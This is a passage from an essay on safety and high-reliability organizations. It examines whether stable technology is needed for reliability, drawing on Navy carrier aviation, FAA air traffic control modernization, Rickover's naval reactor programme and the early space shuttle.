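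In its first months, the group's Crusader squadron flew 4,397 training hours without losing an aircraft through a trainee's mistake. Its commander announced that the Navy now knew the Crusader was not accident-prone, but this was premature. By the rule of three, that many hours without a loss is compatible with a rate as high as 68 losses per 100,000 hours, which is worse than the Navy's overall accident rate in 1955. Of the 1,261 Crusaders built, 1,106 eventually had accidents. Rubel writes as if all of these were wrecked, though the figure does not quite show that.

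The training was probably still an improvement. Dunn (2011), in *Six Amazing Years*, reports that the Navy cut its major accident rate by more than half between 1958 and 1963, while flying some of the most challenging new aircraft in its history. Standard manuals for each aircraft type followed in 1961. Some pilots feared that fixed procedures would make them worse at thinking in an emergency. Dunn's later book, *Gear Up, Mishaps Down*, lists many other possible causes of the long decline in accidents, including better leadership, aviation medicine, maintenance and supply. Since several of these changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

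Settled procedures are one part of the stability condition, and the Navy introduced them while its aircraft were still changing. From 1953 its safety office had also invited anonymous reports of near misses, which it called Anymouse reports. One described a small flash explosion in an oxygen mask. Mechanics had been blaming poor maintenance for such incidents, but an investigation found that a contractor had modified a microphone socket, which allowed the plug to be inserted incorrectly. Investigators thus learned about a cause of accidents in new equipment from an incident that hurt nobody.

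By September 1955 the office had received just over 400 reports in two years, whereas the Navy and Marine Corps had lost 776 aircraft in accidents in 1954 alone. Near misses are usually far more common than accidents, so pilots were probably reporting only a tiny fraction of their near misses.

### During the change or after it?

Much of the improvement came during the change. The Christian Science Monitor cites a congressional analyst's figures showing that losses fell from 1.4 aircraft per 100,000 flying hours in 1957 to 0.5 about 22 years later, a drop of a little under two-thirds. The newspaper's "100,000" is probably a misprint for 10,000, but this does not affect the ratio. If losses followed Dunn's rate of major accidents, most of the drop had happened by 1963, and progress was much slower over the next 16 years, when new fighters were rare.

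Still, a rate of 38 accidents per 100,000 hours is not high reliability, and neither is half that rate. Rubel dates the end of the transition to 1988, when the Navy's accident rate fell to the Air Force's level. Between 1949 and 1988 the Navy and Marine Corps lost almost 12,000 aircraft and more than 8,500 aircrew, an average of about 300 aircraft and over 200 people a year.

Jets did not cause all of these deaths, since the totals include helicopters, trainers and patrol aircraft. Rubel also writes that the accident rate before the Second World War was hardly better than in the early jet years. Piston-engined aircraft all worked in much the same way, and pilots moved easily between them, yet the Navy still crashed them at a very high rate. This suggests that stable technology is not enough for high reliability.

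Keeping old equipment could also be dangerous, and in two cases the Navy became safer by replacing it. *A Short History of U.S. Navy Accidents and Non-Combat Losses* (Cox, 2022) reports that a fire in a hydraulic catapult killed 37 people on the *Leyte* in 1953, and that a catapult explosion killed 103 on the *Bennington* the next year. The Navy replaced its hydraulic catapults with steam ones. In Rubel's account, the Navy overcame the main problems of flying jets from ships only with a new aircraft, the F/A-18 Hornet of 1983.

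The Air Force is a useful comparison because it was adopting jets in the same years. It set up a safety directorate with 525 staff, compared with 25 at the Navy's first safety agency, and punished crews who were at fault. It reached a low accident rate well before the Navy. Rubel blames the Navy's slower progress partly on a culture that prized individual flair. But landing on a ship is also harder than landing on a runway, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of organization. Some of the Navy's later gains also came from outside the Navy. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that the accident rate for all the American services together fell from about 4.3 to 1.5 between 1975 and 1995.

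The Navy of the 1950s learned its main task by trial and error, so it failed one of Rochlin's criteria for high reliability. It could survive this because a typical crash killed a few people and left the ship able to launch aircraft. An organization whose first serious accident might be a catastrophe could not learn the same way.

### What the researchers saw in the 1980s

The Berkeley group followed its two carriers under four captains, from training off California to operations in the South China Sea. The crews were young, and many members were new to their jobs. Half of the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed every forty months.

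Rochlin and colleagues identify three ways a ship kept its skills. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, spent long careers in one line of work and moved around similar ships. Many officers had served on other carriers. People also left a few at a time, so somebody was always aboard to teach the newcomers. Rochlin and colleagues compare the ship to one huge school, in which nearly everyone was both teaching and learning.

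After each refit, a carrier's crew went through a training period called a workup. They spent many weeks handling aircraft one at a time, then many more with gradually fuller decks. One researcher watched a new carrier leave the shipyard with a crew who could not yet park aircraft on it efficiently. Another researcher tried parking aircraft on the ship's scale model and jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard.

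On one carrier the Navy cut the workup by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean. The crew completed the exercise after the referees adjusted the assessment, but Rochlin and colleagues thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. They did not count incidents, so this is the judgement of experienced observers. The episode suggests that a crew's reliability depended on recent practice with a particular ship.

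The Navy was also cautious about new equipment and methods. Crews welcomed changes that would clearly make flying both more reliable and more effective, but resisted novelty for its own sake. They adopted something new only after a unit had tried it at sea and documented an improvement. Operators of advanced radar wrote data down with grease pencils, and crews set the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, by hand.

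The arresting gear had the most impressive record in the study. Crews have to set each of its four engines for the speed and weight of the incoming aircraft, and as many as a dozen people listen in to check the settings. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 arrested landings with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a wrong setting. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 such loss in 83,000 landings. Experienced staff recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years, from which the researchers estimated a rate of about one per million settings. Crews did not document errors that somebody caught in time, so the record does not show how often the checks were needed.

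The rest of the deck was less safe. *Naval Flight Deck Injuries* (1995) found an average of 51 injuries a year for every 100,000 landings on carriers between 1977 and 1986, and about 30 between 1987 and 1990. At the earlier rate, four or five people would be injured during a deployment with 8,000 to 10,000 landings. The researchers had found extraordinary reliability in a task that crews repeated constantly, with simple equipment and immediate results. Even an advocate of the stability condition would expect reliability under those conditions.

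### Must technology be stable, or attention?

Rochlin and colleagues drew almost the opposite lesson, calling the usual civilian mix of "stability, routinization, and lack of challenge and variety" one of the great enemies of reliability. People who meet no surprises stop looking for them. On a carrier, new officers kept questioning how things were done and old chiefs defended it, so they constantly scrutinized even standard procedures.

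In their 1999 paper on collective mindfulness, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld turned this into a general theory. They argue that in a reliable organization, the way people notice and interpret events stays the same, while their actions vary with the circumstances. The older view was that organizations are reliable because they repeat the same routines, but Weick and his coauthors object that a fixed routine cannot cope with an event that nobody planned for. If they are right, an organization can stay reliable however fast its technology changes, provided that people keep these habits of attention.

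Carriers changed often and quickly in the 1950s. Leveson and colleagues would reply that carriers changed too rarely and slowly to test the theory, and they name the angled deck, the steam catapult and the mirror as improvements that the Navy introduced over long periods. But pilots first tried an angled deck in 1952 and were using the mirror routinely by 1957. By the end of 1959 the Navy had finished its basic programme of carrier modernization, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995*, and was flying a whole new family of aircraft.

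The argument of Leveson and colleagues is better supported for the ships that the Berkeley group observed. By the mid-1980s the Navy had been using angled decks and optical landing aids for about thirty years, and new fighter models had become rare. Rochlin and colleagues write that a carrier is never stable, but most of their examples are changes of people, missions and command. Equipment differed only in detail from ship to ship, partly because the Navy could not upgrade every ship at once.

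The crew's habits of attention also depended on settled procedures. During a landing, experienced crew monitored the constant radio chatter only for departures from the correct routine, and reacted almost instantly when they heard one. They could do this because everyone aboard knew the routine. In the early 1950s, when each squadron had its own procedures, a departure would have been much harder to notice.

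Rochlin (1989) later raised the same concern in *The case for experiential knowledge*, a draft working paper. He argues that safe operation of complex technology depends on practical experience, and that technology can change faster than experienced operators can adapt. On a carrier, these operators were the chief petty officers, who could train a new crew every forty months because most of the equipment they had learned on was still in use. The Navy had a good safety record in the 1980s, when its people changed quickly, but not in the 1950s, when its machines did.

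## Air traffic control and the price of slow change

American air traffic control fits the stability condition better than any other organization in the high-reliability literature. Its controllers worked for decades with much the same methods and equipment, and they almost never let two aircraft collide. For most of that time, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, was trying to replace the equipment, often without success. The system's history gives some idea of what an organization gains and loses when its technology is stable.

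### How controllers keep aircraft apart

Three kinds of facility direct air traffic, as Dillingham (1998) explained in *Air Traffic Control*, testimony to Congress from its audit agency. Towers direct aircraft on the ground and within about 5 nautical miles of an airport. Approach facilities use radar to guide aircraft between about 5 and 50 nautical miles from the airport. En-route centres handle the rest of the flight, mostly at high altitude.

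Each facility divides its airspace into sectors, each handled by one controller or a small team. Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, typically 5 nautical miles at cruising height and 3 near an airport, unless one is at least 1,000 feet above the other. Leveson and colleagues add that the FAA reserves different parts of the airspace for different kinds of flight, and that cockpit warning devices also help keep aircraft apart.

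Before an aircraft crosses into the next sector, the controller there has to accept it. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, the sociologist Vaughan (2024) describes how a controller who is too busy answers "unable". The sending controller then has to hold the aircraft, which crowds their own sector and may back up the one before it. Too much traffic therefore tends to cause delays long before it causes a collision.

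Written rules cover handoffs and most other routine work, so controllers who have never met can predict each other's actions. For decades they used paper strips showing each flight's route and altitude, and marked changes on them by hand. La Porte and Consolini also saw colleagues gather informally around the busiest screens when traffic built up, to look for conflicts that the controller in charge might have missed.

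La Porte and Consolini reported about 75 million handlings a year for five years without a midair collision between aircraft under positive control, meaning that controllers were responsible for separating them. This record is extraordinary, but it is slightly weaker evidence than 375 million independent trials would be, because one flight involves several handlings. It also excludes collisions with aircraft that no controller was handling, such as the small private aircraft that strayed into controlled airspace near Los Angeles in August 1986 and hit an airliner, killing 82 people.

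In 1981 President Reagan dismissed thousands of air traffic controllers for striking, so the Berkeley team observed a system that had recently replaced much of its workforce. As on the carriers, the people had changed much faster than the equipment.

### Thirty years of the same system?

Leveson and colleagues were roughly right, from a controller's point of view, that the system had stayed the same for 30 years. In *Q&A with Diane Vaughan, Author of Dead Reckoning* (Au, 2022), Vaughan says that when she sat beside controllers in 2000, she and they wore headsets from the 1960s. The staff of one small tower had taped together the foot pedals that worked their microphones.

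Dillingham lists about $400 million of upgrades to 60 large approach facilities between 1987 and 1997, including new displays and software that warns of possible conflicts. The FAA also moved old display software onto newer computers at five en-route centres, and planned to run the old software of Host, the main computer at every centre, on new hardware. The controllers' tasks stayed the same while the hardware changed, which probably kept carry-over high.

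The FAA's biggest failure, the Advanced Automation System, supports Leveson and colleagues' claim that the agency could not introduce new technology successfully, but not their claim that it could not do so safely. The programme began in the early 1980s and was meant to replace workstations and computers across the country and merge more than 200 facilities into 23. In 1983 the FAA expected to pay $2.5 billion and finish in 1996. By 1994 its estimate had risen to as much as $7.6 billion, with completion as late as 2003, and it cancelled or cut back most of the programme. It had spent $2.6 billion, of which Dillingham counts $1.5 billion as wasted.

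The FAA's requirements let the existing equipment malfunction for up to two hours a year but allowed the new system only three seconds. IBM, the contractor, tried to meet this limit with very complicated software, and by 1994 its programmers had rewritten each line of one key part an average of once. *Advance Automation System* (1998), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, blames overambitious plans, poor oversight and indecision about requirements. The FAA received most of the money it asked for, so funding was not the problem.

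Controllers never used most of this system, so its failure is weak evidence that new technology would have made flying more dangerous. It may be better evidence that an organization with a very good record can, out of caution, demand so much of new equipment that nobody can build it. After 1994 the FAA accepted five minutes of malfunction a year, kept the paper strips, and had the new en-route workstations redesigned to be more like the old ones.

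### Running the new system beside the old

Host stayed in use until the 2010s. In 2002 the FAA ordered a replacement, En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), and planned to have it working at all 20 centres by the end of 2010. The first version was meant to do what Host already did, with a few additions.

According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012), a centre changing from Host to ERAM first ran the new system for four to eight hours during weekday night shifts, then for 48 hours at weekends, then for longer periods on weekdays. Controllers could return to Host throughout. The FAA started with Salt Lake City and Seattle and left harder centres until later. According to AIN's *Eram Development Is Reminiscent of Failed AAS Program* (2013), the much more complex centres at New York, Washington, Atlanta and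 Miami still depended on Host in 2013.

Controllers needed the old system, Host, because its replacement, ERAM, attached flight data to the wrong aircraft, displayed aircraft that did not exist and mishandled some handoffs. Seattle went back to Host in late 2010, and Salt Lake City did so for several hours in November 2011. ERAM had two identical channels so that one could back up the other, but sometimes both failed together or one brought down the other, each time causing a brief loss of air traffic control.

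While testing an emergency fix, engineers found another critical fault that had been in the software for at least a year. Salt Lake City had used ERAM full-time for about that long without the fault appearing, as Littlewood and Strigini would have expected of a rare fault.

The FAA's managers were less careful than its method required. In 2011 an independent assessment team found 17 hazards and judged ERAM not ready for the rest of the country, but the FAA declared it ready. The agency postponed the next sites only when new software was late and joint working groups with the controllers' union called for a halt.

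AIN's *FAA declares new en route automation system operational* (2015) reports that the FAA had ERAM running at every centre by April 2015, after 13 years and $2.48 billion. The FAA had planned to remove a separate backup built on different hardware and software, but modified it so it could stay. Keeping it looks sensible in hindsight, because Carey's *IG Urges FAA Action To Prevent ERAM Outages* later reported seven outages since 2014.

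The old system made it safer to introduce ERAM. ERAM's faults were tolerable because controllers could return to the old system, which they knew well and which could still do the whole job. The carry-over calculation does not include this benefit of stability.

### How controllers absorb change

Vaughan spent time in four facilities around Boston that passed aircraft to one another, in 2000 and 2001, after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2017. The FAA usually makes the same change everywhere, but no two facilities have the same airspace, so controllers asked "How can we make this work here?" and adapted each new rule or machine. Some of their informal fixes worked so well that they became official.

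Her main example is the 2004 merger of Boston's approach facility with a smaller one from Manchester, New Hampshire. Both groups had trained extensively on the new automated equipment. But they had worked elbow to elbow in small, dark rooms where they could overhear one another. The new control room was large and bright, with wider workstations, so controllers could no longer hear their neighbours and supervisors could not reach them quickly. The first two Manchester controllers to train on Boston's harder airspace failed.

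Managers, union representatives and controllers from both facilities then reworked the plan. They split the supervisors' ring of desks into two smaller rings with more exits, and divided the airspace so that some sectors belonged to one group and some to both. They also let Manchester controllers choose whether to train for harder work. The merged facility later became a model for others.

The designers apparently did not count overhearing as part of the safety system, so they did not realize that wider desks would damage it. An organization can easily overestimate carry-over this way, because it knows which equipment it has changed but not everything people used the old equipment to do.

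Controllers have had a legal right to help design and introduce new technology since the 1990s, after several public failures by the FAA. By 1998 they had used this right to raise 98 concerns about the planned workstations for approach facilities, including a pull-down menu that covered the positions of aircraft.

Vaughan sees this repair work as the source of the system's resilience. The inspector general's auditors found that it also carried risks in ERAM. After a mix-up, controllers had to re-enter flight data by hand, which distracted them from the traffic and could introduce new errors. Vaughan chose air traffic control because it gets things mostly right, so her fieldwork cannot show that less safe organizations improvise less.

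Her account of 11 September 2001 is more persuasive. Controllers landed 4,395 aircraft in about two and a quarter hours without incident, which nobody had done before. One controller told her that "if we have to improvise, we improvise from the base", by which he meant structure and routine. Settled procedures left controllers enough spare attention, and enough confidence in what colleagues would do, to handle an operation that no procedure covered.

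That skill can fade. The FAA stopped hiring controllers between 1992 and 2004 and later shortened training to catch up. In Au's interview, Vaughan says that pilots and newer controllers struggled when aircraft came off their automated routes.

### Did old equipment become a hazard?

GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1992) reported that delay had left controllers with 20-year-old equipment. The FAA has since judged 105 of its 138 air traffic systems unsustainable or potentially so. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) attributes this to unavailable spare parts, growing traffic, and a decline in the number of people who understand the outdated technology. The last reason is a difficulty for the stability condition, which assumes that slow change and causal knowledge go together. If a machine stays in use after the engineers who understood it have left, an organization can have plenty of experience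 operating it but understand less and less about why it works.

In April 2025 controllers handling traffic for Newark airport lost radar and radio contact with aircraft for about 90 seconds after a telecommunications failure. No collision followed. GAO says ageing technology has contributed to more delays and more aviation incidents, so it is fair to call old equipment a hazard, though its most visible effect has been delay.

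The worst recent accident had different causes. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was on an established route that could pass within about 75 feet of the approach path to one runway, and its crew had agreed to keep clear of the airliner by sight. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data but had not moved the route. The danger came from a settled procedure that had come to look safe after years of flights without a collision.

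### The cost of waiting

The FAA tried again to modernize in 2003 with a programme called NextGen, which was to add satellite navigation, automation and digital communications. AVweb's *What Happened?* reports that the programme cost roughly $36 billion over more than two decades and brought some improvements, but became known as a cautionary tale. In May 2025 the government announced a much faster overhaul. Congress provided $12.5 billion, and the FAA aims to finish the first phase by December 2028, replacing some radios nine years earlier than it had planned.

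By May 2026 the FAA had replaced about half of 5,170 old copper wires with fibre-optic cable. But it had 11,389 project schedules and no master schedule to connect them. GAO found that the FAA had scheduled multiple projects at the same sites, generally without trying to limit the combined disruption to controllers. Radar was further behind, with 1.6% of installations complete in September, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months*.

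On 13 November 2026 radar and communications failed across much of the country, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 flights were late. Officials first blamed overloaded old technology. A day later, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reported that early investigation pointed to a contractor's work on old equipment at a remote site. The two explanations are compatible. According to the FAA, as cited in *U.S. Air-Traffic Outage Exposes Risks in FAA Modernization* (EconoTimes, 2026), its old equipment became unstable when the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Equipment that handles its usual load may fail when somebody changes what is connected to it, the sort of interaction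 Perrow warned about.

*In its rush to upgrade air traffic control* (Terpstra, 2026) describes warnings in the preceding months that the FAA was moving too fast and with too little coordination. The agency has been more patient with its new traffic-management software. It plans to try the software first in high-level en-route airspace and extend it as the trials succeed, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*.

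Controllers owed most of their safety record to stable tasks and rules, which let them build up experience and rely on one another to act predictably. The FAA could have kept the tasks and rules stable while replacing its wires, radios and computers more often, as it did when it moved Host's old software onto new hardware. By leaving so much of its equipment unchanged, it lost capacity and expertise and built up a backlog of changes. It is now trying to make those changes all at once, and its long safety record is a poor guide to how safely it can do that.

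## Naval reactors: high reliability from a new technology

The US Navy's nuclear reactors are the strongest apparent counterexample to the stability condition. The Navy was putting reactors into submarines while its carrier pilots were learning to fly jets by trial and error, and reactors were at least as new as jets. The Naval Submarine League counts only eight reactors in operation in 1946, three that made material for weapons and five small ones for research. Knowledge about getting usable power from them was scattered through classified files. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955, and the Navy has never reported a reactor accident.

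### What the record covers

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, founded the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, in 1948 and ran it until 1982. The programme reports over 7,600 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident, or any release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). A reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year. DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* gives a more recent figure of 7,700.

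The claim covers reactors, not ships, and it leaves out small faults. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the long-lived gamma radioactivity released near shore has been under 0.002 curie in every year since 1971, which is less than the natural radioactivity in the harbour water that one submarine displaces. Outsiders have checked part of the claim, and the Environmental Protection Agency's surveys of American harbours agreed with the Navy's. The public mostly has to rely on the Navy's word that there have been no accidents at sea.

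By the rule of three, 7,700 reactor-years without an accident are compatible with an accident rate as high as 1 in 2,600 per reactor-year. The Navy runs 97 reactors, so at that rate it would have an accident about every 26 years. Even this bound assumes that evidence from one design applies fully to the next. The record is very good, but it can't show that the fleet would have only one accident in a thousand years.

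The Navy's record also can't be the work of Rickover alone. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) gives a total of 2,300 reactor-years at the end of January 1982, when he left. About 70% of the Navy's reactor-years have come since then.

### Building the plant twice

Rickover's engineers built their first reactor plant twice, once in the Idaho desert and once in the *Nautilus*. The land prototype, Mark I, had the layout of a real submarine plant from the start, and a change to it normally went into the ship's plant as well. Rickover had skipped the first step of the more cautious sequence that people expected. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), an official history, describes that sequence as a test reactor with its parts spread out for study, then a prototype of a ship's plant, and then, perhaps after fifteen years, a combat submarine.

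According to Idaho National Laboratory, Mark I sat inside a full-size copy of two sections of the submarine's hull. The section with the reactor stood in a tank of water 40 feet deep so specialists could study how radiation might leave the hull, bounce off the water and return to the crew's quarters.

The prototype reactor, Mark I, ran before the *Nautilus* did, but shipbuilders were already working on the submarine by then. The Navy's ship designers had wanted to test the prototype first, and estimated that the submarine would then be ready in September 1956 at the earliest. In Hewlett and Duncan's account, Rickover gambled that no law of nature would prevent a Navy crew from running a small, powerful reactor. If he had been wrong, all the work on the ship would have been wasted.

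Mark I first sustained a chain reaction in the spring of 1953, which gave the engineers nearly two years to learn from it before the *Nautilus* sailed. In one test they ran it for 96 hours, long enough to have taken a submarine across the Atlantic. When a steam generator began to leak, the Westinghouse staff argued about whether to shut down. They carried on because they knew that a leak in that place endangered nobody. The decision was still bold, because an accident during the run might have made a nuclear navy politically impossible, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

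Later designs had land prototypes too. The prototype for the carrier *Enterprise* had two reactors, while the ship had eight. Crews and engineers could put a prototype through sudden changes in power and find problems before they occurred at sea.

### Margins and a single reactor type

In 1982 Rickover gave Congress a list of design principles, which Duncan reprints. Engineers should use materials already proven in similar applications, and choose those that left the most room for error in manufacture and maintenance. They should assume that equipment would fail and provide enough spare capacity for the plant to survive it. They should make the reactor naturally stable, so that it would settle after an ordinary disturbance without quick action by the crew. They should prefer simple systems under direct human control to automatic ones.

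Perrow had recommended much the same for dangerous systems. A reactor that settles by itself is less tightly coupled because its operators have time to think. Naval reactors, like air traffic control, may therefore not be a pure test of his theory.

Rickover began with two types of reactor. Westinghouse developed one cooled by pressurized water for the *Nautilus*, and General Electric developed one cooled by liquid sodium for a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, which went to sea in 1957. Both worked, but the sodium system was corrosive and its coolant became highly radioactive, so Rickover ended the work on it. Every later American nuclear warship has used pressurized water. By the end of 1962 the Navy had thirty more submarines under construction, all with the same model of plant, the S5W.

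The designs kept changing after that. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships, counts 562 reactor cores of 33 designs over 75 years, or a new design about every two years. The first submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles, and current ones last over a million. Naval Reactors kept changing the fuel and components but retained the same basic way of producing and removing heat. Engineers could therefore reuse much of what they had learned from earlier reactors, though nobody has published a figure for how much.

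### Who could change what

Nuclear engineers at Naval Reactors headquarters make all major technical decisions, from design to training, and two laboratories work only for the programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined Naval Reactors as a model for NASA. The board considered it crucial that the people who controlled the technical requirements were not those responsible for cost and schedule, so a manager who was running late could not waive a requirement to catch up.

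The programme also records the reasons for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to alter a valve thirty years later can find out why it was specified that way. This protects the programme from the problem seen in air traffic control, where equipment outlasted the people who understood it.

Control extended to very small actions. When shipyard workers replaced a reactor's fuel, they had to follow the written procedure word for word. Hewlett and Duncan describe technicians standing over open manuals and discussing each step until they all agreed, even when the step was only to take nuts off bolts. If they could not agree, they stopped, sometimes for days, until a higher authority decided. Such delays were possible in dock, but the crew of a submarine in trouble at depth could not wait, so they needed a different kind of preparation.

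Rickover insisted that operators know why the plant behaved as it did as well as what to do. The first crew of the *Nautilus* began studying at Westinghouse's laboratory in July 1952, before there was a working plant to practise on. Recruits now take 24 weeks of theory, then 24 weeks of classes and supervised watches at a working reactor, on land or aboard a moored training ship. They must qualify there before joining a crew, and again on the ship they join. Rickover's 1982 principles ruled out training operators on simulators. Naval Reactors now uses them, but only as a supplement.

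### Hearing about small faults

The officer in charge of building Mark I had to send Rickover a private "gripe" letter every week, and Rickover expected him to always have something to report. Rickover also placed his own representatives in shipyards and factories, and they wrote to him weekly. People there called them his spies.

By the time of the Columbia board's investigation, Naval Reactors had several routes for reporting any problem and insisted on hearing minority opinions. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to examine it critically themselves. The programme had no reactor accidents of its own to learn from, so it studied accidents elsewhere. After 1996 it taught more than 5,000 of its people about the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

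These practices closely resemble the habits that Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld described. One difference is that Rickover could be, as Duncan writes, "loud, vociferous, and abusive" in argument, and fear usually makes people hide mistakes. Rickover required reports from several people at once, which may have prevented this, because anyone who kept quiet about a fault risked being exposed by a colleague.

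In *Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (1995), Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender argue that the strong culture Rickover created worked alongside formal rules to make the nuclear submarine, a high-risk system, reliable. This is plausible for the reactor, but the same crews on the same submarines also faced other hazards, with different results.

### The loss of the *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank about 200 miles off New England, in 8,500 feet of water, killing all 129 people aboard. A Navy court of inquiry concluded that a seawater pipe had probably failed in the engine room, and that the water had probably reached electrical circuits and cut power. Many later writers have inferred that the reactor then shut down automatically, as its designers intended, and left the submarine without the propulsion it needed to reach the surface.

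If so, the reactor was reliable in the engineer's sense and the submarine was lost anyway, as with the Mars Polar Lander. The Navy does not count the sinking as a reactor accident. Its surveys of the wreck, the latest in 1998, found that the sediment contained low levels of radioactive cobalt from the cooling system, but found no sign that fuel had escaped.

Two months later, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme to keep water out of its submarines and help them recover from flooding. Leveson and colleagues named it as their clearest case of an organization putting safety first. According to the Columbia board, the Navy restricted each existing submarine's depth and manoeuvres until independent inspectors had recertified it. SUBSAFE grants few waivers. A separate organization checks compliance, and programme managers cannot adjust a requirement without its approval. Some of these ideas came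 from Naval Reactors, which had been applying them to the submarines' reactors for more than a decade.

A second nuclear submarine, the *Scorpion*, sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the *Scorpion* had not been certified under SUBSAFE, and that the programme would probably not have prevented its loss. No certified submarine had been lost by then. Sullivan also said the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years.

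The Navy had decades of experience with submarine hulls, pipes and valves, a much older technology than reactors, but this familiarity had not made them safe. Their record was much worse than that of the reactors, and it improved only after a disaster led the Navy to impose stricter rules. The comparison is imperfect because the *Thresher* was the first of a class that could dive deeper than earlier submarines, so its pipes had to withstand new pressures.

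### Reliable before it was mature?

The history of Naval Reactors can support two opposite conclusions about the stability condition. Either its reactors were reliable before the technology matured, which would mean that critics overstate the condition, or Rickover met the condition early by refusing most changes.

The timing favours the first conclusion. In 1950 the shipbuilder was struggling with a growing number of changes to the Mark I design, and at one point its plans and the Navy's had different dimensions. Two quite different reactors then went to sea within about two years of each other. The technology was not stable, yet neither ship had a reactor accident. In the same decade, the Navy was losing hundreds of aircraft a year.

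But those early years are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The Navy had four nuclear submarines at sea in 1958 and thirty nuclear ships by the end of 1962. If they had run for about 100 reactor-years by then, their clean record would be compatible with a rate of one accident every 33 reactor-years, or about one a year across the fleet. The early reactors may have been extremely safe, or the Navy may have been a little lucky. Most of the evidence that naval reactors were safe came later, after the technology had stabilized.

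The case for the second conclusion is that Rickover stopped exploring as soon as he had a reactor that worked well. His first design principle was to avoid committing ships and crews to "highly developmental and untried systems". Critics in the Navy and the Defense Department accused him of blocking a smaller, lighter and cheaper reactor. Duncan replies that Naval Reactors studied the alternatives and found them unsuitable, and that other navies and civilian power companies also chose pressurized water. But the power companies' choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were partly following Rickover. Hewlett and Duncan write that water-cooled reactors might not have dominated American development without the success of the *Nautilus* and of Shippingport, a civilian power station that Rickover's group also built.

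Refusing change was not enough by itself, either. The reactor that melted at Three Mile Island was cooled by pressurized water too.

The second conclusion fits the whole record better. Rickover's programme is probably the clearest example of the drive for predictability that La Porte and Consolini described. He chose a reactor type early, rather than waiting for reactors to mature, and then limited how far each new design could depart from the last. This counts heavily against the strict reading of the stability condition, under which an organization with new technology can only wait, and supports the loose reading. But it does not explain how the first reactors ran safely in the first few years, before there was much stability to rely on.

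### Knowing how a reactor can fail

Causal knowledge best explains the reliability of naval reactors in the early years. Hewlett and Duncan credit Rickover with seeing in 1946, on far from conclusive evidence, that physicists already understood the phenomena well enough for engineers to build a useful reactor. Engineers still had to find out which materials could survive years of heat and radiation, but they could do this by testing samples because they knew what to test for.

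Several of the programme's methods required this knowledge. To leave a safety margin, a designer has to know which quantity is dangerous and roughly where the danger begins. Mueller and colleagues explain that this type of reactor could release its fuel's radioactive products only if the fuel melted and the sealed cooling system burst. Designers therefore knew to concentrate on temperature and pressure. The fuel's protective cladding corrodes by only a few millionths of an inch a year in seawater, so engineers can predict its condition in a wreck centuries from now.

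Suppliers also had to give critical parts accelerated life tests, which compress years of wear into a short time. These tests are informative only if harsher conditions cause the same kind of failure as normal use, but sooner. The land prototype relied on a similar assumption, that a plant in Idaho would fail in the same ways as its copy at sea. Even controlling design changes required some knowledge of physics, because somebody had to judge which changes were small.

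Knowing the physics was not enough to guarantee safety. In January 1961, an accident at a small US Army reactor in Idaho killed its three operators. The Army had access to the same science as the Navy, and Duncan blames the accident on a lack of the engineering discipline and personal responsibility that Rickover demanded.

Any organization can require weekly fault reports, let technical staff veto schedules, examine its operators and record the reasons for its rules. These parts of Rickover's system depended much less on physics, and a company that builds AI models could start using them at once. At Naval Reactors, though, the engineers who received a report of a leak could usually work out what it might lead to.

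## The space shuttle: experimental technology treated as routine

The space shuttle was the kind of highly developmental system to which Rickover refused to commit ships and crews, but NASA committed its astronauts to it. It was the first reusable spacecraft and the first with wings, and it needed engines and heat shielding that nobody had flown before. On each of two flights, all seven people aboard died.

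### Operational after four flights

President Nixon approved the shuttle in January 1972 and promised it would make travel into orbit routine. NASA had justified the cost by assuming about 50 flights a year. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA chose solid-fuel boosters largely because they were cheaper to develop, though no piloted spacecraft had used them. NASA gave the crew no means of escape because it expected the shuttle to be far safer than earlier spacecraft. Engineers tested the main parts separately and relied on calculations to certify the whole vehicle. The shuttle first flew to orbit in April 1981, with two astronauts aboard.

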